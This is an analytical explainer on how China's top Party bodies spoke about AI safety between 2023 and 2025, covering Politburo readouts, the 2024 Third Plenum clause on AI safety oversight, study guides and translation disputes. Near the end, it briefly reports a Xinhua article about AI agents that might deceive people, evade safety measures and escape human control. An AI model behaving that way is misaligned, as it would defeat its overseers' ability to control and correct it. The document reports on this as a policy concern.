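# What China's top Party leaders said about AI safety, 2023 to 2025

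## How Party statements work and what they said about AI before 2023

The top leaders of China's ruling Communist Party seldom speak publicly about the dangers of artificial intelligence (AI). Between 2023 and 2025, three of their statements drew close attention abroad. In April 2023, the Politburo, the body of 24 senior officials that Xi Jinping heads, included one sentence about developing general AI and guarding against its risks in the summary of a meeting on the economy. In July 2024, the Central Committee, the larger body that the Politburo leads between meetings, promised in a reform resolution to set up an AI safety oversight system. In April 2025, Xi told the Politburo that AI brings unprecedented risks and called for systems to monitor the technology, warn of danger early and respond to emergencies.

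Outsiders study single clauses like these because they have little else. The Politburo meets behind closed doors about once a month, according to the South China Morning Post. The state news agency Xinhua then publishes an official summary, which analysts call a readout. Before the Party began to publicise some of its leaders' meetings in the 2000s, scholars relied on Hong Kong newspaper stories with anonymous and questionable sources, according to the Jamestown Foundation's *The Chinese Politburo Hits the Books*. The Party still does not publish some major documents in full. In November 2021 the Politburo reviewed a five-year National Security Strategy without releasing the full text, the South China Morning Post reported. Analysts therefore compare each new sentence with older ones and look at which topics appear next to it. A new word may reflect a change in the leaders' thinking or only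 a drafter's preference, and analysts can rarely tell which from the published text.

### Who speaks, and with what authority

A Party congress elects the Central Committee every five years. The Committee formally outranks the Politburo, and its full meetings, called plenums, adopt the Party's main policy documents, but in practice the Politburo runs those meetings. At the February 2023 plenum, attended by 203 full members and 170 alternates, the Politburo presided and Xi gave a work report on its behalf, according to the communiqué in *机关党支部理论学习参考* (2023), a study booklet for Party members from the Hefei Institutes of Physical Science.

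The State Council, China's cabinet, and the agencies below or alongside it write regulations, rather than either of these bodies. The most important agencies for AI are the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the main internet regulator; the Ministry of Science and Technology; and the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology. *China’s AI Regulations and How They Get Made* (Sheehan, 2023) traces how these agencies turn Party wording into rules. In December 2020 the Central Committee issued an outline on the rule of law that called for measures on recommendation algorithms and deepfakes. The CAC published draft rules on recommendation algorithms in August 2021 and, with other agencies, final ones that December. Rules on deepfakes followed in November 2022.

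According to Sheehan, the CAC started the process by pressing its favoured issues on the Central Committee, drafted the rules once it had approval, and brought in other ministries as co-signatories at the end. A line in a Party document can therefore be an order to the ministries or a sign that one of them has persuaded the leadership.

Xi set the direction of AI policy, and no ministry would have contradicted his expressed wishes, but the details came from regulators, think tanks and academics. As of mid-2023, Sheehan had found no sign that Xi was managing AI rules in detail, the way he had managed COVID policy.

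### Three kinds of text

The statements of 2023, 2024 and 2025 appeared in three different types of document, and the same words would carry different weight in each.

An ordinary Politburo meeting produces a short readout that attributes nothing to individual speakers. Long strings of instructions follow phrases such as "the meeting pointed out" and "the meeting stressed." Neican's *Politburo meeting* (2021) translates the readout on the National Security Strategy, which mentions AI only in a sentence that runs from controlling the coronavirus epidemic to better governance of biosecurity, cyber security, data security and AI security. Readouts of meetings on the economy take the same form. A sentence on AI in one of them shows that the leaders thought AI important enough to include among current economic tasks, but the readout is too short to explain what they meant.

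A plenum resolution is much longer and covers all areas of policy. The Third Plenum, which comes about once every five years, produces the Party's blueprint for economic and social reform. Plenum documents have great authority but few details. A promise in one obliges the ministries to do something but doesn't specify exactly what or by when. In its translation of an earlier plenum document, *Proposal of the Central Committee of the Chinese Communist Party* (2020), the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University noted that the Central Committee had set no quantitative measures of success and, as usual, had left those to later plans.

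Of the Party's statements, the readout of a Politburo study session gives its subject the most space. An expert usually lectures the Politburo on one topic and Xi closes with remarks, which Xinhua summarises under his name. The session doesn't adopt anything, so the readout matters because Xi is the one speaking.

On 25 April 2025 the Politburo held both a meeting on the economy and a study session on AI, and each produced a readout. *5月份全校师生理论学习指南* (2025), a political reading list for all staff and students at Beijing Institute of Technology, includes both readouts as required reading. Its optional readings include an essay on Xi's AI remarks, written by Gao Wen, the computer scientist who lectured at the previous AI session in 2018. The first audience for such texts is the offices, universities and Party branches inside China that have to act on them or at least be able to repeat them.

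### How a study session is made

Hu Jintao, Xi's predecessor, began the Politburo's collective study sessions in December 2002. Under Xi, the Politburo has held one roughly every six weeks, typically in the afternoon after a full meeting, according to a translator's note in CSET's *At the 20th Collective Study Session of the CCP Central Committee Politburo* (2025).

Either a leader names the topic of a study session, or staff of the Party's General Office choose one from current issues and send it up for approval, the Zhengzhou Evening News (2010) reported from interviews with lecturers. Gore (2020), in *The Chinese Communist Party Politburo Collective Study Sessions*, adds that other Party bodies and major policy institutions can propose topics, and presumes that the general secretary makes the final decision. The Central Policy Research Office, which advises the leadership, then looks for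 a lecturer with help from the relevant ministries. Gore presumes that the office also vets the lecture.

Lecturers at the Politburo's collective study sessions prepare for months. Zhao Shukai, a researcher at a State Council institute, got an unexpected telephone call in the summer of 2006 and gave his lecture four months later. Qin Yaqing, a scholar of international relations, said he prepared his 45-minute talk over four months and several mock seminars. Chiculture's *Collective Learning at the Political Bureau* describes three months of preparation and three trial lectures as normal. Lecturers must also meet requirements for voice, tone and speed.

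At each session, the Politburo and other senior officials meet in Zhongnanhai, the leadership compound in Beijing. The standard format is 80 minutes for the lecture, 30 for questions and discussion, and 10 for the general secretary. Xi tends to take longer. Gore estimates from the length of the published text that Xi's speech at the first session he chaired, in November 2012, lasted 45 to 50 minutes. Xinhua then publishes a summary that gives the topic, the lecturer's name and selected parts of Xi's remarks, but leaves out the discussion. The full text of his speech sometimes appears much later. The Party did not publish Xi's November 2015 speech on Marxist economics until August 2020.

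Xi's staff spend months fitting each lecture to his priorities before he speaks, so few policies probably start in these sessions. An anonymous contributor to the newsletter ChinaTalk argues that the sessions mostly settle and broadcast the leader's existing view. Gore goes further, finding that under Xi they have come closer to "political charade" than to learning. His evidence is partly that all 88 lecturers in Hu's first term were scholars, whereas Xi invited 35 non-scholars in his. Some sessions have no outside lecturer. In January 2023, according to People's Daily Online's official table of sessions, *二十届中央政治局集体学习*, Politburo members studied economic strategy on their own and then discussed it.

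Some evidence points the other way. Zhang Li, an education official who lectured in 2006, believed that the discussion of rural schools after his talk had led to higher subsidies for poor students. But he was judging his own influence, and the example dates from Hu's time.

Even a session that only confirms a policy can affect lower levels of government. In October 2019 the Politburo held a study session on blockchain, the record-keeping technology behind cryptocurrencies. ChinaTalk points out that the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology quoted the session in its 2021 guidance on blockchain. The effect was modest and slow, but officials were clearly still using the text.

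### Safe, secure and controllable

Much of the argument over what Chinese leaders think about AI is about how to interpret the word *anquan* (安全), which can mean either safety or security. Sheehan (2024), in *China's Views on AI Safety Are Changing—Quickly*, writes that it can cover, among other things, extreme risks from advanced AI, the cybersecurity of models, and the control of politically sensitive content. Chinese drafters can leave the meaning open, but English translators have to choose a word. Neican's version of the 2021 readout uses "safety" for food and medicine and "security" for AI.

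*Anquan* is hardest to translate in the Party's standard slogan on AI, which calls for the technology to be *anquan*, reliable and controllable (安全、可靠、可控). DigiChina, a Stanford University project that translates Chinese technology policy, used "secure, reliable, and controllable" in 2018. CSET's translators used "safety" in 2025. The editor of DigiChina's *Forum*, a collection of specialists' comments on the 2025 session, says that no English version is quite right and that the best one depends on context.

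"Controllable" is no clearer, because the slogan doesn't specify who is to control what. It can mean that China controls its own technology, with chips and software that no foreign government can cut off. It can also mean that the people running an AI system can predict what it will do and stop it if they must. A model that Chinese engineers trained on Chinese chips would fully meet the first standard but might still fail the second by behaving in ways that nobody intended.

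The April 2025 readout contains both ideas. In a passage on chips, Xi asked for "autonomously controllable" (自主可控) hardware and software, meaning free from foreign dependence. He used the slogan itself in a separate passage on risk. Earlier texts seldom offer such a clear contrast. Sheehan judges that for years the context pointed to national security and sovereign control, not the technical safety of the systems.

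### What the leadership had said by the end of 2022

The slogan appeared in the State Council's national AI plan of July 2017, before the Politburo took an interest in it. The plan set the goal of making China the world's primary AI innovation centre by 2030. In DigiChina's *Full Translation* (2017), the slogan follows a list of possible harms: disruption of employment, violations of privacy, and challenges to law and to international relations. The drafters seem to have had social disruption in mind, since neither national control nor runaway machines quite fits that list.

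Fifteen months later, on 31 October 2018, the Politburo held its first study session on AI. The lecturer was Gao Wen, a Peking University professor who sat on the committee advising the government on the 2017 plan. DigiChina's *Translation* (2018) gives the full readout, in which Xi talks almost entirely about AI's opportunities. He calls AI a strategic technology, says he wants China in the front ranks of research, and lists AI's uses in industry, medicine, education, city management and policing.

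Xi turns to risk at the end, in two sentences. He asks officials to analyse and prevent potential risks, to protect the people's interests and national security, and to ensure that AI is "secure, reliable, and controllable". He then asks for research on legal, ethical and social issues, and for laws and ethical principles to match. He names no particular danger. The wording fits Sheehan's reading fairly well, since Xi had said earlier in the remarks that core AI technologies must be "firmly grasped in our own hands". But he also called for research on ethics, so sovereignty was not his only concern.

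Nothing in the 2018 readout suggests that Gao raised the risk of catastrophe from advanced AI when he lectured to the Politburo. Three years later, in 2021, he co-authored a paper on artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that matches or exceeds people across most tasks. He and his co-authors discussed the possibility that such a system might improve itself until it far surpassed human abilities, and argued that the result would be catastrophic without countermeasures. Sheehan reports that in 2024 Gao was describing such AI as a distant possibility.

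Plainer language about human control came from below the top leadership. In September 2021, an expert committee under the Ministry of Science and Technology issued ethical norms for AI that asked developers and users to "ensure that AI is always under human control", as translated in CSET's *Ethical Norms for New Generation Artificial Intelligence Released* (2021). The same committee had written eight principles for "responsible AI" in 2019, and its seven members included executives from the retailer JD.com and the facial recognition company Megvii, according to *Lofty principles, conflicting incentives*, a report by MERICS, a German think tank that studies China.

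Sheehan treats this as the first hint that worries about the most advanced AI had entered Chinese policy. The hint is faint. The same passage covers a person's right to refuse an AI service, to withdraw from it and to shut a system down at any time, so the committee may have been thinking of consumers at least as much as of uncontrollable machines. CSET also notes that the document has no enforcement procedure or penalties. It came from one ministry's advisers, so it is weak evidence of what the Politburo believed.

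Two months later the Politburo listed AI security last in its National Security Strategy readout, again without explanation. The binding rules of the period had a narrower aim. The CAC required *anquan* assessments of recommendation algorithms and deepfake tools, and Sheehan says the purpose was to stop politically sensitive content and protect citizens' economic and social rights. The CAC and its partner ministries finished the deepfake rules on 25 November 2022, five days before OpenAI released ChatGPT.

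## The April 2023 Politburo meeting

On 28 April 2023, five months after OpenAI released ChatGPT, the Politburo met to discuss the economy. The readout covers consumer demand, private business, foreign investment, housing, local government debt, jobs and summer electricity supplies. It has one sentence on AI:

> 要重视通用人工智能发展，营造创新生态，重视防范风险。

A literal translation is: attach importance to the development of general AI, foster an ecosystem for innovation, and attach importance to guarding against risks.

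In the first part the leaders picked out a technology, in the second they asked for conditions in which companies and researchers can develop it, and in the third they gave a warning. The drafters used the same verb, 重视 (*zhongshi*, "attach importance to"), for developing general AI and for guarding against risks, so the two are grammatically equal, though development comes first. *Zhongshi* is also a mild verb. Earlier in the same paragraph, the leaders asked for more charging points, more energy storage and better power grids to support electric cars, but on AI they didn't ask anyone to build anything or write a rule.

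Most English versions don't repeat the verb, so they lose the balance of the Chinese. The official translation, Xinhua's *Xi presides over meeting on economic work* (2023), uses much more alarming language about risk than the Chinese. *China to speed up high-quality development, deepen opening-up in economic work* (2023), from the state broadcaster CGTN, is milder, as is *China’s leadership wants to embrace AI advances but also control risks*, an early South China Morning Post report by Jiang and Feng. *Xi Talks AGI + The UK’s S&T Policy Renaissance*, a ChinaTalk issue by Irene and Westgarth, makes risk prevention a priority. Only Heide's *Beijing Policy Interest in General Artificial Intelligence is Growing*, a post for the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a British research organisation, uses the same verb both times.

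| Version | 重视, of general AI | 重视, of risk | 通用人工智能 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Xinhua | "importance must be attached" | "remaining on high alert" | artificial general intelligence |
| CGTN | "attach importance" | "pay attention" | general artificial intelligence |
| Jiang and Feng | "pay attention" | "take … into account" | AGI |
| Irene and Westgarth | "attention must be given" | "prioritizing" | general artificial intelligence |
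| Heide | "importance should be attached" | "importance should be attached" | general artificial intelligence |

The sentence closes a paragraph on modernising industry, after points on scientific self-reliance and electric cars. AI was already part of that policy. In December 2022, the Party's annual economic conference had called for faster development and use of AI, according to *人工智能产业布局提速* (2023) on the news site Huanqiu. In April, the Politburo added the word "general" and the warning.

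### General AI or AGI

The wording in the last column of the table matters because, in English, "artificial general intelligence" (AGI) implies a machine as capable as people, whereas "general-purpose AI" can describe a chatbot that drafts letters and writes code. If the Politburo meant AGI, it endorsed the pursuit of human-level machines, but if it meant general-purpose AI, it wanted Chinese companies to catch up with ChatGPT.

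Specialists at CSET disagree about whether to translate the Chinese term as "general purpose AI" or "AGI". One translator preferred "general purpose AI" in a note to *The Race to General Purpose Artificial Intelligence*, an essay by Song-Chun Zhu, who directs a state-backed institute for general AI in Beijing. According to the note, Chinese writers usually mean a broadly capable system, not one that resembles human cognition. William Hannas and Huey-Meei Chang, also of CSET, disagreed in an interview with Mercy Kuo of *The Diplomat*. They said that the researcher Pei Wang had proposed the Chinese term for the same concept that his colleague Ben Goertzel popularised as AGI. Their team had studied thousands of Chinese documents and found that writers used the two terms interchangeably, often with "AGI" in parentheses after the Chinese.

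Context sometimes shows which meaning of the Chinese term is intended. In January 2025 the Chinese military's newspaper published Rong and Hu's *Reflections on Warfare Brought by AGI* (2025), an article by two scholars at China's National Defense University. It spells out the Chinese term once and then switches to the English acronym, which the translator takes as a sign that they meant the transformative kind of AI. The Politburo's drafters gave no similar indication of which meaning they intended.

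The state-run *Economic Daily*, which explains the Party's economic policies, quoted the Politburo's sentence and defined general AI as a system with "universality, autonomy, creativity, and learning capability", in Heide's translation. A versatile chatbot might not be autonomous or creative enough to meet this definition, but the definition doesn't require human-level ability either. It is also the newspaper's interpretation, and the Politburo may have meant something less exact.

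*AGI Has Quietly Become Central to Beijing's AI Strategy* (Johnson 2025), published by the Jamestown Foundation, makes the boldest case for reading the term as "AGI". It argues that since 2017 AGI has gone from an implicit aim of Chinese policy to an explicit one. The translator of *Reflections on Warfare Brought by AGI* objects that Johnson relies on uses of the Chinese term, many of which fit general-purpose AI better. Johnson also does not mention the April 2023 sentence, even though it was the most authoritative use of the term that year. Chan (2026), a China specialist at the Brookings Institution, told a committee of the US Congress that achieving AGI is not Chinese policymakers' goal. "General AI" is the safer translation because, like the Chinese term, it leaves open whether AGI or general-purpose AI is meant.

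### Which risks?

Investors saw the meeting as a promise of support for general AI. That day, the broker Zheshang Securities told clients in *政治局会议有哪些值得关注？* (2023) that general AI would be an important direction for policy. It defined the term as machines that think like people and recommended seven markets to watch, including smart cars, home appliances and care for the elderly. Heide also stressed that the meeting promoted general AI, which no earlier Politburo readout had done. Heide saw this as a change of course, since the 2017 national plan and later documents had rarely mentioned general systems.

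Jiang and Feng instead led with the warning, writing that China's leaders had "gone public with their concerns" about AGI. They read it as another of Beijing's mixed signals on services like ChatGPT. In ChinaTalk, Irene covered the news under the heading "Is Xi a Doomer?", using AI slang for someone who expects advanced AI to end in catastrophe. Irene asked what the Politburo meant by preventing risk and answered that only time would tell.

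The readout attributes the sentence containing "AGI" to the meeting, so Irene went slightly too far in also thinking this was the term's first appearance in a statement attributed to Xi himself. The term was already familiar below the top leadership. Irene and Westgarth mention a 2019 article in the state prosecutors' newspaper on the criminal liability of "AGI robots", and an "AGI Innovation Park" that Beijing's city government began funding in 2021.

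The sentence is very weak evidence that the leaders feared a catastrophe. Elsewhere in the readout they named specific dangers, which were small banks, insurers and trusts, homes that buyers had paid for but not received, and hidden local government debt, but they named none for general AI. The Chinese phrase, 防范风险, just means "guard against risks", so it could cover harm from the technology or money wasted on it. Within weeks, experts in the Huanqiu article were raising concerns about waste, warning local governments against rushing into AI and duplicating one another's projects.

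Political content is a more likely candidate. That April, the CAC had published draft rules requiring companies to submit generative AI products for a security assessment before release. Jiang and Feng say the purpose was to keep out material on subverting the regime, violence and pornography. Texts from experts close to the state had a similar emphasis. In *Chinese Assessments of AI*, Arcesati and Creemers analysed four newly translated Chinese documents and found worries about public opinion, leaks of government data, crime, mass unemployment and American dominance. Creemers concluded that managing risk came first where the regime's security was at stake.

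Some Chinese scientists were worried about much worse dangers. *US-China perspectives on extreme AI risks and global governance* (Wasil and Durgin, 2024), which collected public statements from technical and policy leaders, found experts in both countries concerned about AI systems escaping human control. But Sheehan (2024) writes in an article for the Carnegie Endowment that it was at first unclear whether such concerns were spreading beyond scientific research. The Politburo could have mentioned loss of control in April 2023, since Gao Wen and his co-authors had supplied the vocabulary two years earlier. The drafters instead chose a phrase that fits almost any danger, probably on purpose.

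### What Beijing's city government did with it

The city of Beijing, home to many of China's leading AI companies and institutes, issued measures on general AI within four weeks of the meeting, on 23 May according to Johnson. In the opening, which closely follows the Politburo, the city promises to create a suitable environment for innovation and to emphasise risk prevention. The English summary from the Beijing Municipal Government (2023) lists 21 measures: three on computing power, three on data, five on models and algorithms, six on applications and four on supervision.

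Officials called the need for computing power "urgent", and Heide suggests that American restrictions on chip exports had made it more pressing. The city planned a partnership between Alibaba's cloud business and a local supercomputing centre, with subsidised capacity for teams building large models, and hoped to use more machines in neighbouring Tianjin and Hebei. It recruited nine initial data partners, planned a data trading platform and considered opening more of its own records for training. Its research programme covered reasoning, AI agents that act on their own, and alternatives to large models such as brain-inspired systems. The six measures on applications included medicine, finance and self-driving cars.

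By Heide's account, the safety part had three main elements. Independent non-profits were to develop tests for models. Regulators were to carry out security assessments of any model with "social mobilisation capabilities", meaning the power to sway public opinion on a large scale. The city also wanted more research on "intent alignment", or getting AI systems to do what people intend, which is a central problem for anyone worried about losing control of advanced AI. This call for research went well beyond anything in the Politburo's sentence, and the city's English summary omits it.

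The measures focus far more on promoting AI than on safety. Only four of the 21 deal with supervision, and in one of those the city offers to help companies with security assessments and algorithm registration. A fifth, on evaluating models, is listed with the plans for building them. Counting measures is a crude way to judge priorities, since one could cost more than ten others, but other local governments had similar priorities. On 31 May Shenzhen announced a group of AI funds worth 100 billion yuan, Huanqiu reported. Later policies from Shanghai and Guangdong also dealt mainly with development, according to AI Safety in China, a newsletter from the consultancy Concordia AI, though Shanghai wanted a national centre to test models for safety/security and ethics as well as ability.

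The Politburo probably didn't start the programme. Beijing's municipal government had supported an institute for general AI since 2020, so its officials may have had most of the programme ready before the April meeting. The Politburo's sentence gave them national backing and wording for the opening.

### The security meeting of 30 May

On 30 May Xi chaired the first meeting of the new Central Committee's National Security Commission. This Party body coordinates security policy among institutions and advises the Politburo, according to Trivium China's *Feeling AInsecure* (2023). Xinhua's *Xi urges accelerated efforts to modernize national security system, capacity* (2023) reports that the meeting called for work to "improve the security governance of internet data and artificial intelligence". The meeting mentioned AI alongside political security and internet data, whereas the April Politburo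 meeting had mentioned it alongside electric cars.

Heide translated the same call as "a raised level of AI safety governance". *Anquan* can mean either "safety" or "security", but Heide's version leaves out internet data, which makes the phrase sound much more like a reference to the safety of AI systems. In the full passage, "security" fits better. Political security came first on the meeting's list, and Greitens (2023), in *National Security after China's 20th Party Congress*, describes regime security as central to Xi's concept of national security.

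According to the readout, the Commission also told officials to prepare for "worst-case and extreme-case scenarios". It was talking about national security in general rather than AI in particular, and the early warning system it approved was for national security risks of every kind. That same day, hundreds of researchers and executives abroad signed a statement calling the risk of extinction from AI a global priority. Associated Press' *China warns of artificial intelligence risks, calls for increased national security measures* (2023) reported the two events together, but the shared date was almost certainly a coincidence.

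The Associated Press also quoted a Beijing newspaper as saying the meeting reinforced the need to assess potential risks, protect the people's interests and national security, and keep AI safe, reliable and controllable. Those instructions match Xi's remarks to the Politburo in October 2018 almost phrase for phrase, and they don't appear in Xinhua's English report of the May meeting, so the newspaper was probably repeating the old text as background. If so, the meeting's statement on AI was at most part of one clause. It still showed that the leadership now counted AI among its national security tasks. At the time, Bishop (2023), in *National Security Commission meets*, thought security was taking priority over the economy for Xi.

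### Human control, for a foreign audience

Xi announced the Global AI Governance Initiative on 18 October 2023 at the Belt and Road Forum, a summit for countries in China's overseas infrastructure programme. The Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Global AI Governance Initiative* (2023) gives the full text, which is far more explicit about risk than the sentence from the April Politburo meeting. It refers to "unpredictable risks", misuse by terrorists and organised criminals, disinformation, military AI, discrimination and theft of personal data. It proposes testing AI systems according to their level of risk, and calls on developers to ensure that AI "always remains under human control".

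This was nearly the wording of the science ministry's 2021 ethical norms. China's ambassador to the United Nations, Zhang Jun, had also included human control among China's principles at a Security Council briefing in July, according to AGORA's *2023 Remarks by Ambassador Zhang at the UNSC Briefing on AI* (2023), an entry in a database of AI policy documents. A phrase from one ministry's advisers had reached an initiative that Xi announced in person. But the foreign ministry left human control out of the core points it listed on launch day in the *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson’s Remarks on the Global AI Governance Initiative* (2023). The list instead had "secure, reliable, controllable and equitable", which is the old slogan with one word added.

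Much of the *Global AI Governance Initiative* is about China's place in the world. It opposes "exclusive groups" that obstruct other countries' AI development, and "unilateral coercive measures" that disrupt supply chains, a fairly plain reference to American chip controls. It also calls for equal rights for developing countries and supports talks on an international AI institution within the UN framework. On 23 October, Zhang sent the Initiative to the UN secretary-general for circulation to the General Assembly (Zhang, 2023).

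The text set no penalties and did not bind Chinese companies. In early November, however, Gao Lin, who headed the cybersecurity coordination bureau at the CAC, China's internet regulator, proposed using it as a guiding framework for technical standards, according to SESEC, a European project that follows Chinese standard-setting.

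## The July 2024 Third Plenum resolution

From 15 to 18 July 2024 the Central Committee held its Third Plenum and adopted a long resolution on economic and social reform. Xi had aimed the Global AI Governance Initiative mainly at other countries, but a plenum resolution gives work to China's own ministries. One sentence was about AI safety:

> 加强网络安全体制建设，建立人工智能安全监管制度。

The first half promises stronger cybersecurity. The official English version of the CPC Central Committee's *Resolution of the Central Committee of the Communist Party of China* (2024) translates the second half as "institute oversight systems to ensure the safety of artificial intelligence". Sheehan translates it more literally as "Establish an AI safety supervision and regulation system." The Chinese is a verb followed by a string of nouns, with no word for "ensure", and 监管 (*jianguan*), officially translated as "oversight",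 is closer to "regulation". Adding "ensure" makes the purpose sound a little clearer than in the original, while "oversight" makes what the state will do sound a little softer.

Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China* (2025) points out that the Party's translators chose "safety" for *anquan*, whereas translators of some earlier documents had used "security". This is modest evidence of what the drafters meant, or at least of what the Party wanted foreigners to understand. However, the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), an American think tank, published a translation of a Party study guide in which the same clause refers to "AI safety" in a heading and "AI security" in the next line.

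### Four mentions of AI

A deputy director of the Central Policy Research Office told reporters that the resolution has 60 articles and more than 300 important reform measures, according to *Science and Technology Daily*. In *Tech Policy at the Third Plenum*, a ChinaTalk post, Bit Wise counts four mentions of AI in the resolution.

| Subject of the passage | What the Central Committee promises | What appears beside AI |
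|---|---|---|
| New industries (article 8) | Better policy and governance for strategic industries | Aerospace, new energy, biomedicine, quantum technology |
| International cooperation | More multilateral platforms | Green development, energy, tax, finance, disaster mitigation |
| The internet (article 40) | Better mechanisms for developing and managing generative AI | Online public opinion, protection of minors |
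| Public security (article 51) | An AI safety oversight system | Disaster relief, food and drug safety, biosafety, cybersecurity |

Of the resolution's passages on AI, only the one on public security does not mention developing it. The Central Committee set a single deadline for every reform in the resolution, the 80th anniversary of the People's Republic in 2029, and gave no earlier date for AI. Ministries could therefore do very little about the AI oversight system for several years and still meet that deadline.

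### What the position suggests

The clause doesn't define AI safety, so Sheehan infers its meaning from its placement in the resolution. It appears in the national security section, in the article on public security. That article covers, in order, emergency response and disaster relief, workplace accidents, food and drugs, monitoring and early warning for biological dangers, and cybersecurity and AI. Sheehan concludes that the leaders meant large-scale threats to the public, comparable to natural disasters, industrial disasters or epidemics. He is confident that they did not mean politically sensitive output from chatbots, because the resolution deals with generative AI separately, in the article on the internet.

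The verbs in article 51 also give his reading some support. In the official English, the Central Committee will "improve", "refine" or "strengthen" almost everything else on the list, which means those systems already exist. AI oversight is the one system it will "institute". By July 2024 China already had binding rules on recommendation algorithms, deepfakes and generative AI, so the drafters apparently didn't regard those rules as the oversight system they wanted.

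But the clause's position in the list is only a rough guide to its meaning. Cybersecurity, the item closest to AI and in the same sentence, suggests hacked or leaking systems at least as much as a catastrophe. Workplace accidents and unsafe food can also harm just a few people at a time. The list is good evidence that the clause is about physical or technical harm to the public, but weaker evidence that the harm has to be enormous.

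In the resolution, the Central Committee also named no particular danger, put no ministry in charge and didn't say whether the regulator could test a model, license it or stop its release. The Economist's *Is Xi an AI doomer?* (2024) describes a turf war over AI regulation in which the industry ministry told researchers to test models for threats to humans, while the science ministry and the economic planners wanted faster development. It also reports that most security officials thought falling behind America was the bigger risk.

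### The official explanations

On 24 July three state publishers launched five books on the plenum, according to Xinhua's *CPC plenum documents, study guides released* (2024). Two were booklets containing the resolution and the communiqué. One companion volume to the resolution is a collection of essays by state councillors and ministers, which CSIS's *Guidebook on the Resolution of the Chinese Communist Party (CCP) Central Committee* introduces in English. Another is a question-and-answer book, Study Press and Party Building Books Publishing Press' *100 Questions for Study and Guidance on the Resolution*. Its question 97, on why China needs the new system, deals directly with the AI clause.

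The compilers give three reasons. First, AI is developing fast and may change employment, upset law and social ethics, invade privacy and challenge the norms of international relations. Second, China needs AI for economic growth, but a disruptive technology may bring risks that are hard to predict, so China should learn from past cases of "development first, governance later" and regulate AI as it develops. Third, a regulatory system at home will help China take part in global governance and lead it. On this last point, the compilers mention American safety standards, European legislation and the British AI safety summit with apparent approval, but object to "walled gardens" in AI.

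The same answer also helps clarify what the Politburo meant by general AI in April 2023. It refers to "general AI as represented by large models and generative AI" and says this has already made a breakthrough. The Chinese term here means systems like ChatGPT, not a future machine with human abilities. This is one text from a year later, but it comes from the Party's own publishers.

Foreign readers had very different impressions of question 97. Sheehan describes an official explainer that lists risks to employment, privacy and the norms of international relations but doesn't explicitly mention the extreme dangers that Western safety researchers discuss. The Economist quotes a study guide for Party officials on sacrificing safety for growth and on the fate of mankind. All of these phrases appear in question 97, so Sheehan and The Economist were almost certainly reading the same few paragraphs.

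An opinion article in *People's Daily*, the Central Committee's newspaper, came closer to the Western debate. In Sheehan's translation, it called for research on "frontier safety technology" and on the "safety and controllability of general-purpose large models". This is the clearest official link between the plenum and the risks of the most capable systems. But an opinion article has much less authority than a resolution, and a call for research is not regulation. State media were already covering such dangers. According to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #17*, Xinhua published an article on 17 July, during the plenum, about AI agents that might deceive people, get around safety measures and escape human control.

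### Did Xi edit the study guide?

The guide would be much stronger evidence of Xi's views if he had worked on it himself. The Economist wrote that he was said to have edited it personally. Kwan Yee Ng went further in *AI Policy in China*, a talk on her work at Concordia AI, describing the official study materials as "co-edited by President Xi" and other members of the Politburo Standing Committee, the small group at the top of the Politburo.

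According to CSIS's introduction to the *100 Questions*, teams at two publishing houses compiled the book, one under the Party's Propaganda Department and the other under its Organization Department. The introduction doesn't mention Xi, and Xinhua's launch report names no editors. Ng spoke of the study materials in general, so the claim about Xi may apply to another of the companion volumes. Unless a title page with Xi's name turns up, it is safer to assume that Party staff wrote question 97 to match their understanding of the leadership's position. It is still an authorised explanation, but it isn't evidence of the words Xi himself would choose.

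### The case that Xi fears extreme risks

The Economist argued in August 2024 that China has its own "doomers", who think uncontrolled AI could threaten humanity's existence, and that they were gaining influence over "accelerationists", who stress AI's benefits. It called the plenum Xi's clearest signal yet that he took the doomers seriously.

Much of the argument rests on who had access to Xi. In Beijing in July 2023, Henry Kissinger, the former American secretary of state, warned Xi about catastrophic AI risks. Several of the Chinese scientists worried about such risks are eminent and close to the state. Xue Lan, who chairs the state's expert committee on AI governance, thinks AI may threaten the human race. Andrew Yao, the only Chinese winner of the Turing Award, computer science's highest prize, said in July 2024 that AI poses a greater existential risk than nuclear or biological weapons.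 In June, Xi had sent Yao a letter praising his work on AI.

The letter shows that Xi respects Yao, which matters in a system where senior academics advise on policy, but it is weak evidence that Xi shares Yao's fears. The Economist says that Xi praised Yao's work, not his warnings, and Yao had done much else worth praising. He gave up a career at leading American universities to return to China in 2004, and Sheehan notes that graduates of the elite class he founded at Tsinghua University have started leading AI companies. Even if Xi only wanted China to win the AI race, he would have had good reason to write to Yao. But Yao had been raising safety issues in public since about 2020, and in October 2023 he co-authored a paper warning that unchecked AI could end in human extinction, which evidently didn't deter Xi from writing to him.

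The Economist's quotations from the study guide are somewhat less forceful in context. It quotes a call for China to "abandon uninhibited growth that comes at the cost of sacrificing safety". The Chinese word for "uninhibited", 粗放, is a standard term in Chinese economic writing for growth that relies on adding more resources, and the CSIS translators of the *100 Questions* render it as "extensive". The Economist also writes that, since AI will determine "the fate of all mankind", it must always be controllable. Those are separate points in question 97, where the line about mankind opens the passage on global governance and supports the conclusion that all countries care about regulating AI and that China should help to lead them.

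A sceptic could go further and argue that question 97 is mostly stock language. Its list of harms, from jobs to international relations, closely follows the one in the State Council's 2017 AI plan. Its instructions on managing risk come from Xi's 2018 remarks to the Politburo. The Economist was struck by the call for regulation to be pre-emptive rather than reactive, but the compilers ask for the same change in question 95, which covers national security risks of every kind. Party writers routinely say that development and security must go together, and officials can use the formula to argue for either one. Yin Hejun, the science minister, used an old Party slogan in 2024 to argue that development, including in AI, was China's greatest source of security.

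Zhang and Li (2025), in *Establishing an Artificial Intelligence Security Regulator System in China*, call the oversight system both a necessary response to AI's risks and a first step toward releasing new sources of economic growth. Both work at the industrial economics institute of the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, so their interest in growth is unsurprising, but their article appeared in a series on studying the plenum's message.

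The sceptic's argument that these are stock phrases fits the study guide better than the resolution. Leaders had previously called for AI to be safe and controllable without promising an institution to ensure it. In July 2024 the Central Committee promised a system for doing so, listed it alongside measures for epidemics and disasters, and set a deadline.

Sheehan ended up between the two positions. His first reaction to the clause, in a social media post that Bit Wise quotes, was "Big deal, imho", and he called it the clearest sign so far that concern about AI safety had reached the top leadership. By late August, after reading the official explanations, he described a "mixed picture". He thought the Party saw AI safety as a matter of large-scale threats to the public and planned to act, but that outsiders could not tell which threats it had in mind or what it would do. He added that the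 leaders were at least as worried about falling further behind the United States.

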